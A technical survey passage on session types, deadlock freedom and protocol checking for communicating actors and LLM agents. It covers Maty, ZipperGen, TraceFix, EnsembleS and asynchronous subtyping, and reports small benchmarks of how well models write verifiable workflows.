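Fowler and Hu's language, Maty, lets a program wait for a message without blocking. Maty programs are made of actors, which each have a mailbox and react to one message at a time. The language has no receive instruction. Instead, an actor that needs a message installs a handler, a piece of code that runs when the message arrives, and goes back to its mailbox. In the meantime it can handle messages from any other session.

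In Maty, M1 receives C1's order, sends its question to M2, installs a handler for the reply and can then handle other messages. When M2's question arrives, M1 answers it. M2 does the same, so both customers get their answers, and C1's answer no longer depends on whether C2 has ordered.

The type checker still restricts each handler to the messages the actor may send at that point in the session, and requires the handler to either finish the actor's part or suspend where the type calls for a receive. Fowler and Hu prove that if each protocol is safe and deadlock-free by itself, and every handler terminates, then communication always eventually becomes possible in every ongoing session. The number of sessions need not be known in advance. In one of their case studies, any number of robots share a warehouse that only one may enter at a time, and the programs for the door and the warehouse handle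 all the robots concurrently.

The condition that handlers terminate matters for an LLM agent because an actor runs one handler at a time. If M1's handler calls a language model and the call never returns, M1 stops serving any of its sessions unless a timeout ends the call.

A merchant may also have a business reason to wait. Suppose M1 has one item left and cannot tell M2 its stock until it knows whether C1 will take the item. In the core language, an actor may suspend only before a receive, so M1 cannot delay its reply. The protocol needs another label, such as "unsure", that M1 can send immediately. Fowler and Hu also describe an extension in which an actor can set a session aside when its own send is due and return to it later. Both merchants could then hold back their replies until they had heard from each other, and neither would ever send one. For this extension, Fowler and Hu prove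 only a weaker result, which allows a system to stop with sessions whose sends no actor has resumed.

### Loops, starvation and fair termination

Even without a deadlock, a participant may wait forever. If the two stuck merchants run alongside two other agents that exchange status reports without end, some participant can always take a step, so the whole system is free of deadlock by Yoshida and Gheri's definition. Coppo and colleagues call this "infinite chatter" and require a stronger property, global progress. Hou and colleagues prove that every pending message in a single session can still get through, and global progress requires this across all sessions at once. It still allows unfilled roles, since the missing participants may join later.

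A message that can get through may still never do so. One cause is an endless loop, as when the approver A in the refund protocol keeps asking for details. Another is starvation, in which a participant could get its turn at any moment but others always go first. For example, if M1's mailbox always holds messages from other sessions, M1 might never get to C1's message. Maty's theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that communication becomes possible. The guarantee also applies to each session as a whole, so it holds in the refund loop even if A and M keep exchanging messages and C never gets an answer.

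Fair termination is a stronger property, and a liveness property in the full sense. A system has it if, from every state it can reach, some continuation leads to the end. Every run then finishes, under the fairness assumption that a run does not avoid the end forever while the end remains reachable. The refund loop has this property because A can send a decision each time round, but a system of two agents whose protocol contains only status reports does not. No participant waits forever in a fair run of a fairly terminating system, so fair termination implies global progress for every session.

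Ordinary subtyping does not always preserve the property, because it accepts an approver that always asks for details and never decides. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* therefore uses a stricter relation called fair subtyping. The method also excludes services that are meant to run indefinitely, and Fowler and Hu did not want to restrict Maty to sessions that end. Nor does the method remove the earlier problem, because *Fair Termination of Multiparty Sessions* still relies on its cut-like rule to prevent deadlocks between sessions.

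When a language model makes the decision, fairness is an assumption about the model. A checker can confirm that the approver's code has a branch for "approve", but the model may choose "more details" every time it gets the same kind of input.

### Sessions that nobody planned

Suppose the model inside M1 sends a query to a third merchant, M3, halfway through C1's order. None of the programmers expected this, and M3 may already be waiting for M2, which is waiting for M1.

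Under the tree rule, the new session is safe if M1 creates a new agent for the sub-task and connects to it by one channel, because that agent has no other connections. If M1 instead connects to M3, which already exists, ruling out a loop requires knowing the whole network, and M1 sees only its own part.

Priorities require less shared knowledge, because each company can check its own program as long as the published types include the priority numbers. M1 must send C1 an answer numbered 4, so the reply from M3 needs a number below 4, and M3 may wait only for messages with even lower numbers before it replies. If M3's published numbers do not meet these conditions, M1 has to refuse the session or find another supplier.

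The analysis of services is hard to apply to agents because they learn whom to contact while they run. Coppo and colleagues show that when one program sends another the name of a service, this can create a dependency that was not visible in either program's code, which can lead to a deadlock. They therefore allow programs to send only the names of services that every program uses in the nested way. A directory of agents would have to list only such services, and nobody can check whether a black-box agent's listing is correct.

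Maty does not need a map of the network or an agreed order. But its full guarantee holds only when the question is part of the customer's protocol, as it was for M2, because M1 is then waiting for a message in that session and may suspend. The question to M3 belongs to a separate session. M1's next step in C1's session is to send a message, so M1 has to use the extension to set C1's session aside, and no theorem guarantees that M1 will return to it.

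## Choosing among protocols known in advance

A buyer B and a seller S both know two ways to trade:

```
ship first:  S → B : goods   . B → S : payment . end
pay first:   B → S : payment . S → B : goods   . end
```

Both protocols project, and both owners have checked their programs against both. B's agent selects "ship first", because B doesn't want to pay for goods that never arrive. S's agent selects "pay first", because S doesn't want to ship goods that nobody pays for. They now follow these local types:

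```
B, ship first:  S & goods   . S ⊕ payment . end
S, pay first:   B & payment . B ⊕ goods   . end
```

If buyer B waits for the goods before paying and seller S waits for payment before shipping, both wait forever. Neither program violates its type, so a monitor on either side would detect no error. Conformance doesn't prevent this deadlock because the theorems cover only programs that follow projections of the same global type. The opposite mismatch, in which B pays at once and S ships at once, works if messages wait in queues, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

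*Dynamic Protocol Selection in Open and Heterogeneous Systems* calls this a protocol mismatch and notes that the agents may fail at a task they could have completed with a better selection. Choosing protocols at design time would avoid the problem, but Quenum and Aknine object in *Enabling Agents to Dynamically Select Protocols for Interactions* that this severely limits how open a system can be to new protocols.

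### The library as one choice

The mismatch disappears if one role makes the choice and tells the others. Call this role the selector, K. The whole library then fits into one global type:

```
K → B : { shipFirst . K → S : shipFirst .
                      S → B : goods . B → S : payment . end,
          payFirst  . K → S : payFirst .
                      B → S : payment . S → B : goods . end }
```

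S's parts in the two branches both begin by receiving from K, with different labels, so they merge into one offer:

```
S :  K & { shipFirst . B ⊕ goods   . B & payment . end,
           payFirst  . B & payment . B ⊕ goods   . end }
```

This works for any number of protocols and roles. Every role starts by receiving K's label, and the labels all differ, so merging does not need to compare what comes after them. The combined type therefore projects whenever each protocol in the library does. It is an ordinary global type, so the theorems on conformance and deadlock freedom apply to it unchanged. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) uses the same kind of labelled choice and proves deadlock freedom and liveness for sessions whose types come from projection.

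K can be an LLM agent. Its local type lets it send either label to B but then requires it to send the same one to S. A program passes the check if it queries the model once and sends the answer to both, but fails if it queries the model again before sending to S, because the second answer might differ. *On Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, 2019) identifies a similar need in another notation for agent protocols. Its method adds a "decision structure" to separate the choices an agent is free to make from those that earlier choices have already settled.

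They also examined what it means for one agent to send a message to a second agent "before" sending one to a third, as K does here. K can always send the two labels in that order, on any network. But if the designer requires B to receive its label before K writes to S, K can't ensure this unless communication is essentially synchronous. Session types need only the weaker meaning, that K sends the labels in order. A quick buyer may pay before S has received its label, and the payment then waits in the queue until S has read the label.

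The announcements cost one message for every role except the selector, though some roles can do without. In the refund library, where the merchant M may skip the approver A for small sums, M can be the selector:

```
C → M : request .
M → A : { ask  . A → M : { approve . M → C : refund  . end,
                           deny    . M → C : refusal . end },
          skip . M → C : refund . end }
```

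A learns from the label "skip" that no question is coming, so it stops waiting for one. The customer C needs no announcement, because its parts in the two protocols merge into the same offer of a refund or a refusal as before. Bollig and colleagues announce every choice explicitly. This requires more messages, but a role that took no part in the choice can then never make projection fail.

This approach has two further limitations. Every program needs a branch for every protocol in the library, so K cannot announce a new protocol until each program has code for it and has passed the check again. There can also be only one selector. If B and S could each open with a proposal, and the first proposal determined the choice, the protocol would have a branching point with two possible senders. Stutz and D'Osualdo showed that no general test exists for branching points of this kind.

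Different teams can write the protocols in the library. *Hybrid Multiparty Session Types* (Gheri and Yoshida, 2023) gives an algorithm that combines separately written subprotocols, including ones that interact with each other, into a single global type, and proves that the combination preserves deadlock freedom and liveness.

### When one program can stand in for another

A program that an agent finds at run time will rarely have exactly the local type that the protocol gives the role. Subtyping defines which differences are harmless. A substitute may accept more messages than the role requires, and it may send fewer of the messages the role allows:

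```
p & { m1 . T1, …, mk . Tk, extra }   may replace   p & { m1 . U1, …, mk . Uk }
p ⊕ { m1 . T1, …, mk . Tk }          may replace   p ⊕ { m1 . U1, …, mk . Uk, extra }
```

In both rules, each T must itself be a permitted replacement for the corresponding U. A send must keep at least one label, and only `end` may replace `end`.

A store might need a courier of type `Store & deliver . Store ⊕ ref . end`, which receives a delivery order and returns a reference number. A courier that can also receive the label "collect" is a safe substitute, because the store will never send that label. A courier that may answer "full" instead of a reference number is unsafe, because the store has no code for that answer. If the protocol had allowed both answers, a courier that always sends a reference number would be a safe substitute.

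In the trading library, a seller that knows a third protocol can still play S. A seller that knows only "pay first" cannot, since K might announce "shipFirst". But this seller can safely take part if K announces only labels that every participant supports. A load-time check can compute these common labels and block the session if there are none. Agents with different owners would first have to exchange their lists of labels, which is a much simpler negotiation than the kind standards such as Agora are meant for.

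Asynchronous subtyping, a more permissive relation, also lets a program send some messages earlier than its type prescribes. This is why the opposite mix-up between B and S was harmless.

Sikaroudi's library for LLM agents applies a related test to agents that extend other agents. A team might write a refund agent that follows company policy and let others add features to it. The library ignores the steps an extension adds and checks that the rest of every run is a possible run of the original agent. In Sikaroudi's example, FastRefundAgent adds a step, instant_refund, that leads straight to the state "refunded". The library rejects it with an error message that lists the bypassed steps. An extension also can't let the model make a decision reserved for a human. The test is weaker than subtyping because the extended agent need not offer every choice that the original offered, so another program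 that relies on a dropped choice could still get stuck.

### Finding partners at run time

*Multiparty Session Types for Safe Runtime Adaptation in an Actor Language* (Harvey, Fowler and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a compiler can still give guarantees when programs look for their partners at run time. In the paper's language, EnsembleS, each actor's code names the session type it follows. The compiler checks the code against this type and keeps a compact copy for use at run time.

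An actor finds a partner by calling `discover` with a session type, a description of the channels it needs, and a query about other properties, such as a sensor's battery level. The search returns only actors with exactly that session type. The compiler has already checked those actors, so the searching actor doesn't need to inspect their code.

Ordinary global types assume that all participants are there from the start. EnsembleS instead uses explicit connection actions, which Hu and Yoshida, in *Explicit Connection Actions in Multiparty Session Types*, introduced for participants that are optional or join later. In this version of Harvey and colleagues' online store, a double arrow means that the message also connects its receiver to the session:

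```
Customer ⇒ Store : login .
μt . Customer → Store :
     { item    . Store → Customer : price . t,
       address . Store ⇒ Courier : deliver .
                 Courier → Store : ref . Courier leaves .
                 Store → Customer : ref . Store leaves . end,
       quit    . Store leaves . end }
```

The customer asks for prices any number of times and then either gives an address or quits. If the courier were present from the start, standard projection would reject this protocol unless the store also sent the courier a message after every price request and when the customer quit, much as M has to send C "still pending" messages. With explicit connections, a courier that nobody has invited isn't waiting for anything in the session, so the store doesn't need to send it these messages. The store can also wait for the address before it chooses a courier.

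With this extension, a protocol can be unsafe even if its projections exist, so Harvey and colleagues follow Scalas and Yoshida in examining all the states that the local types can jointly reach. Whenever one role connects to another, the invited role must not already be in the session and must be able to accept the message. To rule out deadlock, they also require that every connected role can eventually act, that every message sent can eventually be received, and that the session stops only when everyone has finished.

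For programs whose protocols meet these conditions, Harvey and colleagues prove that each actor follows its session type, and that the system can always take another step unless every actor has terminated or is ready to accept a connection. The second theorem assumes that every search succeeds. A store that searches for a courier when none exists would wait forever, so they suggest a timeout that raises an exception.

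The store also gets an exception if a suitable courier exists but is busy or has terminated when the store tries to connect. The store can catch the exception and try again. Otherwise, it drops out of the session, and any participant that then tries to communicate with it also gets an exception, which can make the whole session fail. The theorem rules out endless waiting but allows this failure, so the customer may get no delivery.

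An actor can also replace another actor's code while the system runs, for example to fix a bug. In one of the paper's examples, a main program finds all actors with a certain serial number and a version below 4 and replaces their slow sorting method with a faster one. The new code must follow the same session type, and it takes effect only when the actor next returns to the start of its main loop. By then the actor has finished its part in the current session, so its code never changes partway through that part.

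Harvey and colleagues' largest example is a client for the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. The client finds a root server, asks it where to look, disconnects, and then does the same with one zone server after another until it has the address. The zone servers all play the same role in the same session, one at a time.

EnsembleS has three main limits:

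- Discovery and replacement require identical types. The search skips a courier that accepts one extra message, although subtyping shows that it would be safe. Harvey and colleagues leave this to future work.
- An actor can take part in only one session at a time, so the store serves one customer and then the next.
- A participant that leaves a session can't come back and continue from where it stopped. Whoever plays the role next starts from the beginning. Otherwise the store might mistake a new courier for the one that took the parcel.

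Fowler and Hu's language Maty removes the limit of one session and prevents the pay-or-ship mismatch without a selector. Actors in Maty register for roles at access points, each of which belongs to a single protocol, and a session starts once every role is filled. If B registers for "ship first" and S for "pay first", no session starts. Registering doesn't block, so B and S can continue with other work or also register at the other access point. But if both register at both access points, two sessions may start and B may buy the goods twice.

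### Protocols that agents can read

Researchers on multi-agent systems wanted agents to choose protocols by reasoning about them. In *Using Constraints and Process Algebra for Specification of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols*, Miller and McBurney objected to the usual practice of hard-coding protocols into agents, because changing a protocol then requires changing every agent that uses it. Protocols in their framework, RASA, are "first-class", meaning that each one is a document in the running system that agents can inspect, share and combine with others.

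A step in a RASA protocol has a condition, a message and an effect. In the RASA paper's bidding example, the seller may send "accept" only if the bid is higher than the current price, and the effect is that the bid becomes the current price. An agent can therefore work out where a sequence of messages would lead before it sends the first one. A session type that lists only labels would show that the seller may accept or reject, but not when it may do so or what the result would be.

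*Annotation and Matching of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols* (Miller and McBurney, 2008) describes how an agent searches its library for a protocol that achieves a goal. A protocol is a weak match if at least one way of running it achieves the goal, and a strong match if it can run and every way of running it does. Proving a match for each protocol whenever the goal changes would be slow, so the agent works out once, for each protocol, the most precise condition that holds after every possible run. It stores this condition as an annotation, which it can also share with other agents. If the condition contradicts the goal, the agent can discard the protocol without a proof. Branches make the annotations slow to compute, since an agent may have to test up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n variables to find what the outcomes of two branches have in common.

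This kind of matching does not prevent the pay-or-ship mismatch. If the goal is that buyer B has the goods and seller S has the money, both protocols are strong matches for both agents. Miller and McBurney leave the choice between matches to each agent's other criteria, and B and S disagree on those because each would rather let the other go first. They would get stuck a quarter of the time if each tossed a coin, but they get stuck every time if each picks the protocol that is safer for its owner. An LLM agent that reads the two descriptions and looks after its owner's interests would have the same problem.

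### Switching to another protocol during a run

In *Global Protocols as First Class Entities for Self-Adaptive Agents* (Ancona, Briola and colleagues, 2015), a controller chooses the protocol and can change its choice later. Each "protocol-driven" agent runs an interpreter that holds its current protocol and works out which messages the agent may send or receive next. A separate policy selects which of the permitted messages to send. In an LLM agent, the model could make this selection.

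The controller changes the protocol by sending an agent a "switch" message that contains the new global protocol or its name. The interpreter then does the following:

1. It checks whether the current protocol allows a switch at this point. If not, it keeps the request for later.
2. It checks whether the sender has the authority to order a switch.
3. It runs a clean-up procedure that the agent's programmer has supplied.
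4. It projects the new global protocol onto the agent and continues with the result.

Ancona and colleagues tested this on agents named after characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. Bilbo guards a treasure room, and other hobbits ask to enter. When ogres approach, the controller, Gandalf, switches Bilbo and three others to an emergency protocol for moving the treasure. Bilbo's normal protocol permits a switch at any time, but the emergency protocol permits one only after its exchanges have finished.

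Ancona and colleagues argue that if all agents follow projections of the same global protocol, the system complies with it by construction. During a switch, however, some agents follow the new protocol while others follow the old one, and messages from the old one may still be in transit. If a message arrives that the current protocol does not allow, the interpreter passes it to another policy, which the programmer also supplies. In the tests, Bilbo ignored hobbits who wrote during the emergency, though they were still waiting for a yes or a no. When such a hobbit's timer runs out and it has nothing to send, the interpreter stops, so the hobbit does not wait forever but never gets an answer.

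A leftover message can do more harm if it looks like one used in the new protocol. Suppose B and S are trading under "pay first", and the controller switches both to "ship first" just after B sends its payment. S must now send the goods, and B waits for them. If the payment arrives before S sends the goods, S does not expect it and may discard it. If it arrives afterwards, S is waiting for a payment and mistakes it for the new one. In both cases, B pays a second time when the goods arrive.

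S could not notice the problem because it had received nothing when the switch request came, so as far as it could tell, the trade had not begun. This suggests that designers should let a participant switch only when no message sent to it under the old protocol can still be in transit. The rule has to hold at every point in the conversation that the participant cannot distinguish from its current one, so S must not switch while it is waiting for a payment. But if S stays in the old protocol and B switches before paying, B waits for goods and S waits for money, which is the original mismatch, so they also have to switch at the same point in the conversation.

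The library type does both if it becomes a loop, with the switch as a choice at the start of each round:

```
μt . K → B : { shipFirst . K → S : shipFirst .
                           S → B : goods . B → S : payment . t,
               payFirst  . K → S : payFirst .
                           B → S : payment . S → B : goods . t,
               stop      . K → S : stop . end }
```

All three roles have projections, so the theorems also apply to the switches. The agents don't have to wait for the network to empty between rounds. At the end of a "ship first" round, B may send its payment, read K's next label and start the next round while the payment is still in transit. S must receive that payment before it reads its own next label, and B's messages arrive in the order B sent them, so S cannot confuse an old payment with a new one.

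This is slower in an emergency. In Ancona and colleagues' system, a switch request goes to the front of the agent's queue and takes effect at the next point where the protocol permits it, which for Bilbo is immediately. In the loop, K can't send its label until the current trade is over, so if S never ships, K can never send it. A designer can allow earlier exits by adding branches to the trade, but each branch then needs messages telling everyone involved that it was taken, just as C needed a refusal in the refund protocol.

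Ancona and colleagues' library consists of complete protocols with named participants. Ferrando's *Parametric Protocol-Driven Agents and their Integration in JADE* replaces the names with parameters. A designer writes the exchange between a server and one client once, and an agent fills in the clients at run time, for example at a switch. The system then makes one copy of the exchange for each client, runs the copies in parallel, and projects the result onto each agent. Ferrando calls this a limited form of dynamic protocol generation. The set of clients can change from one switch to the next, but the order of messages stays as the designer wrote it.

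## Protocols that a language model writes and a checker tests before they run

When no stored protocol fits, as with the damaged piano, a language model can write one at run time. Its draft may contain any of the faults described so far, so a checker tests it at load time instead of compile time. The model writes the whole protocol, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Projection then turns an accepted protocol into one program per role before any agent sends a message.

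This changes the theory little, because the protocol is still fixed before the session's first message. But in practice, the owners of all the roles must be willing to run the programs that projection produced.

### The piano refund in ZipperGen

Bollig and colleagues built ZipperGen around a small language of messages, local actions, conditionals and loops. A model might write the piano refund as follows, with C for the customer, M for the merchant, I for the inspector and R for the carrier (the notation is slightly simplified):

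```
msg C(photos, address) → M(photos, address)
msg M(photos) → I(photos)
act I : damaged = inspect(photos)
if damaged@I then {
    msg M(address) → R(address)
    act R : receipt = collect(address)
    msg R(receipt) → M(receipt)
    msg M("refund") → C(outcome)
} else { }
```

The action `inspect` may call a language model or an ordinary function, or ask a human. The checker treats all three as an opaque function from photos to true or false. The annotation `@I` assigns the decision to the inspector.

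The checker confirms that each message has the type its receiver expects and that each condition uses only variables its owner has. If the model had written `if damaged@M`, the checker would have rejected the workflow, because M never received the inspector's finding.

The workflow has another gap, since the inspector tells nobody what it found. In a global type, I would have to send M its finding, and M would have to write to both C and R even if the piano turned out to be undamaged, or merging would fail. ZipperGen fills the gap itself. For each conditional, it collects the roles that take part in either branch and has the owner send each of them the decision in a control message. Three of the four local programs then look like this:

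```
I:  receive photos from M
    damaged = inspect(photos)
    if damaged   send "yes" to C, M and R
    else         send "no" to C, M and R

M:  receive photos, address from C
    send photos to I
    receive decision from I
       if yes    send address to R
                 receive receipt from R
                 send "refund" to C
       if no     stop

C:  send photos, address to M
    receive decision from I
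       if yes    receive outcome from M
       if no     stop
```

In a loop, the owner sends a control message at the start of each round and another when the loop ends. Bollig and colleagues show with a tiny workflow that some signal like this is unavoidable. In this workflow, A keeps tossing a coin as long as it shows heads, and B must take one step for each toss. Only A sees the coin, so B can't know how many steps to take unless A tells it.

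Control messages can also be necessary even when every role eventually receives a message. In another example, a planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer, and an orchestrator must read the reviewer's critique before the executor's result. The executor may finish first, and an orchestrator that read messages as they arrived would then read the result before the critique. The control message indicates whether the orchestrator should wait for a critique.

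Control messages let projection succeed even if the model's protocol leaves out a necessary notification, but they add messages. For a damaged piano, the global type needs one message to announce the finding and ZipperGen needs three, while for an undamaged piano both need three. Control messages also connect roles that would otherwise not communicate, so the customer's program now has to receive messages from the inspector. That is no problem when one company runs all the roles, but it may be when the customer's program belongs to somebody else.

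### What the deadlock proof covers

Bollig and colleagues prove that the projected programs can carry out every run of the workflow, and that every complete run of the programs is a run of the workflow once the control messages are removed. The proof is difficult because roles move at different speeds, so one may be well into the second half of a workflow while another is still in the first. The central lemma shows that the slower roles can always complete the first half consistently with what the faster ones have already done.

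Deadlock freedom follows from this lemma. Every partial run of the projected programs can continue to a complete one. Bollig and colleagues checked the definitions and proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Since the theorem holds for every well-typed workflow, including one that a model has just written, ZipperGen doesn't need to search for deadlocks at load time.

This deadlock-freedom property has the same form as fair termination, but the theory allows every loop condition to be either true or false, so a loop whose condition never becomes false still counts as deadlock-free. Bollig and colleagues assume that loops end, and their theorem covers only finite runs. In their medical example, two models exchange diagnoses until they agree, and ordinary code stops the loop after a maximum number of rounds. A planner that writes "repeat until the text is good enough" without such a limit would pass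 the same check.

The theory also assumes that actions return, so if `inspect` never returns, C, M and R all wait for a decision. Bollig and colleagues do not claim fairness either, so starvation remains possible.

The proof covers only the language in the paper, which has no construct for running conversations in parallel. ZipperGen's website, *Global workflows for LLM agents*, shows a workflow that runs an email loop and a chat loop in parallel, with several roles shared between them. The theorem does not cover this case, and sharing roles between conversations is how the two merchants got stuck.

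### Planning at run time

A ZipperGen programmer can mark one action of a workflow as a planner and give it a list of worker names and permitted actions. When the run reaches this action, a model receives the syntax rules and the input values and writes a workflow for the workers. By default, the model may write only a sequence of the listed actions. The programmer has to allow conditionals, loops and new actions separately.

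ZipperGen then checks the workflow, projects it and runs it. The workers get their own channels and can't use the outer workflow's roles or variables. They communicate with it only by returning a value. This resembles the sub-task arrangement that is safe under the tree rule, but actions with effects outside the workflow could still cause deadlock. For example, two workers could block each other if each held a database lock the other needed.

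Bollig and colleagues tested six models on a small planning task. Each model had to write a workflow in which three calculator agents evaluate (2 − 4) · (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), for x = 2 or x = 3. When x = 3, the last division is by zero and the whole result should be 0, so the workflow needs a conditional. Each model had ten cases, five for each value of x, and up to eight attempts per case. After a rejection, the model received its workflow back with the checker's error message.

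| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts on average, which suggests that the error messages helped, although the extra attempts alone might have been enough. The checker accepted every GPT-4.1 workflow on the first attempt, but four results were still wrong. All the wrong results came from workflows that set only the division to 0, not the whole expression, and so returned −10. GPT-4.1 therefore handled division by zero correctly in only one of five cases.

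These are old models, from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little about current ones from their acceptance rates. But whichever model writes a workflow, the checker can accept it even if it is incorrect. A workflow that returns −10 can have the same types and message structure as one that returns 0, and ZipperGen's checker has no information about which of them the user wanted.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) narrows this gap by giving each step preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean then checks that each step's preconditions hold when the workflow reaches it. Somebody has to write these conditions, and the check assumes that a model can produce output that meets the postconditions if its input meets the preconditions. This is a much stronger assumption than ZipperGen's, which is only that the output has the right type.

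Other load-time checks are for workflows that developers write. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts the graph of steps from the source code of common agent frameworks and checks properties such as which steps are reachable. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) also relies on a graph that the developer fixed in the code. When a model writes workflows during a run, each one needs its own check, so the check has to be fast and automatic.

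### Finding deadlocks and repairing them

ZipperGen prevents deadlock by restricting what a model can write. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write each agent's program separately and then searches for deadlocks.

The language model first lists the agents, the channels between them, the labels each channel may carry, and any locks. A lock protects a shared resource, such as a file, that only one agent may use at a time. The language model then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms, and marks every decision an agent may make as "either … or …". A model checker called TLC tries every order in which the agents could act and every decision they could make. If TLC finds a violation, it returns the steps that led to it, and the language model uses them to repair the programs. This repeats until TLC finds no violations.

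In one task, four researchers get figures from a data analyst and send their sections to a reviewer, and an editor assembles the paper. TLC found a 97-step trace that leads to a deadlock in the draft protocol. The analyst stops after serving each researcher once. When the reviewer later asks one researcher for a revision, that researcher asks the analyst for new figures and gets no reply. The researcher is then waiting for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer.

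The repaired analyst records which researchers have finished and accepts requests from any researcher in any order. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

ZipperGen's language rules out this mistake, because every message has both a sender and a receiver, and a loop ends for all its participants together. It also can't express the repaired analyst, because it has no way to accept whichever request comes first. TraceFix allows more protocols, but requires a search at load time.

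Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write protocols for 48 tasks. Thirty of the protocols passed the TLC model checker at the first attempt, including only 4 of the 16 for hard tasks. The other 18 protocols passed after one to four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. The protocols for all nine tasks that involved locks but no messages passed at the first attempt, including the one for the textbook problem of seven philosophers who share seven forks. In the other tasks, the faults came from messages combined with retries, branches or long exchanges. TLC took less than a minute on every task and usually less than a second, so the check itself is fast enough to run while a user waits.

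#### From the verified text to the agents

TraceFix puts each verified program into an agent's prompt for a language model to follow. A monitor blocks messages and lock requests that the protocol doesn't declare, but it doesn't check the order of steps. TLC's result therefore applies only to the PlusCal text, and the agents' behaviour depends on how well the models follow that text.

To measure the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with the same monitor and either a protocol that had failed TLC or a repaired, verified one. With the failed protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. With the verified protocols, 14.1% still did, even though TLC had found no deadlock in those protocols.

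A larger comparison, on all 48 tasks with GPT-5 mini, varied the way the agents ran:

| How the agents ran | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol-derived prompt, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator handles all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

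The mediator was best at preventing deadlock but worse than both prompt-based designs at completing tasks. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, while agents with more freedom often worked around the failure. Local programs from ZipperGen are about as rigid as the mediator, because ordinary code performs every message step. A planner would have to write branches for failed tool calls into the workflow in advance.

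With a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, average task progress fell by about 15 percentage points in the two designs that enforce the protocol and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

#### What the bounded search leaves open

TLC can search every state only because the model it checks is finite. By default, TraceFix allows at most three waiting messages per channel and reports a violation if a run would exceed this. Xia and colleagues repeated the search for the five hard tasks with the most channels, using bounds of three, five and seven. Four passed at every bound. The fifth, a manufacturing task, reached the five-minute limit at every bound, including the default, but still counts among the 48 successes. Xia and colleagues explain that the search can handle some hard tasks only with a lower bound or simpler retry rules.

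Five of the 29 repairs were made because a search took too long. A model that simplifies its protocol to speed up the search may remove behaviour that the task needs, and the verification then applies to the simplified protocol, not the intended one. In the paired test, verified protocols clearly helped on tasks that had failed because of deadlocks, but results were mixed on tasks that had timed out.

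TraceFix doesn't check liveness either. Xia and colleagues left it out because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, and requiring every run to end would exclude protocols that allow this.

### Rewriting one role

An agent that controls only one role can't replace everybody's program, but it may still want to change its own. The subtyping rules given earlier already let it accept more messages and send fewer of the permitted ones. When messages wait in queues, some changes of order are safe too:

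```
q & b . p & a . T   may become   p & a . q & b . T    if p and q differ
q & b . p ⊕ a . T   may become   p ⊕ a . q & b . T    even if p = q
q ⊕ b . p ⊕ a . T   may become   p ⊕ a . q ⊕ b . T    if p and q differ
```

A role may therefore read a message earlier than planned if all the messages it skips come from other senders. It may also send a message earlier than planned, ahead of receives or of sends to other roles. In each case, the message may move ahead of only finitely many steps. Two messages from the same sender to the same receiver can't change places, because the queue keeps them in order. A role may never delay a send until after a receive, since the other side might be waiting for that message.

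The buyer in "ship first" has the type `S & goods . S ⊕ payment . end`, which may become `S ⊕ payment . S & goods . end`. A buyer that pays immediately can therefore join "ship first" without causing a deadlock, but its owner risks paying for goods that never arrive, which the original order avoided.

The rules even permit replacing an approver with one that says yes before it reads the question. The original approver's type is `M & ask . M ⊕ { approve . end, deny . end }`. Removing the option to deny and moving the answer ahead of the question gives `M ⊕ approve . M & ask . end`. This is a valid subtype because the answer waits in the queue until M reads it.

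The merchant can't pay early in the same way, because a send may move ahead of a choice only if it occurs in every branch, and "refund" occurs only after an approval. But if the designer had replaced "refund" and "refusal" with one label, "result", containing yes or no, the merchant could send it before hearing from the approver. An asynchronous subtype check therefore preserves communication safety and deadlock freedom but may not preserve an order that the designer cared about. ZipperGen's projection keeps such an order, so an action stays after a human approval if the workflow places it there and makes it depend on the approval.

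*Precise Subtyping for Asynchronous Multiparty Sessions* (Ghilezan, Pantović and colleagues, 2020) defined the relation for any number of participants and proved that it is exact, meaning that every replacement it permits is safe and every replacement it forbids would cause an error in some system. However, *Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (Bravetti, Carbone and Zavattaro, 2016) had already proved that no algorithm can decide the relation in all cases, even for two participants. Several earlier papers had stated or conjectured the opposite.

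The problem is that postponed receives can accumulate without limit. Suppose the old program replies after every two messages and the new one after each message. A checker that compares them round by round has to store one more postponed receive each round. Such a growing list can work like the memory of a queue machine, a simple device that reads symbols from the front of a queue, adds others at the back, and can compute anything a computer can. For any such machine and input, Bravetti and colleagues construct two types that are in the subtype relation exactly when the machine does not accept the input. No program can decide acceptance for every machine and input, so none can decide the subtype relation for every pair of types. The relation becomes decidable under some restrictions, for example if every receive in both types has only one possible label.

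### Models that propose safe replacements

*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes Syntropy, a system in which a language model proposes subtypes and a checker tests them. The running example is a program that receives updates from two clients, p and then q, and sends a combined result to a store. Syntropy might propose a version that reads q's update first, or one that always sends the same kind of result. A version that ignores q's updates would be unsafe.

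Syntropy checks at two levels. After each fragment the model writes, a quick filter tests whether the unfinished type could still become a valid subtype, and drops the type if it couldn't. A more thorough check then tests each finished type. It recognises recurring patterns in loops so that it always stops. It accepts only valid subtypes but, because the problem is undecidable, also rejects some valid ones.

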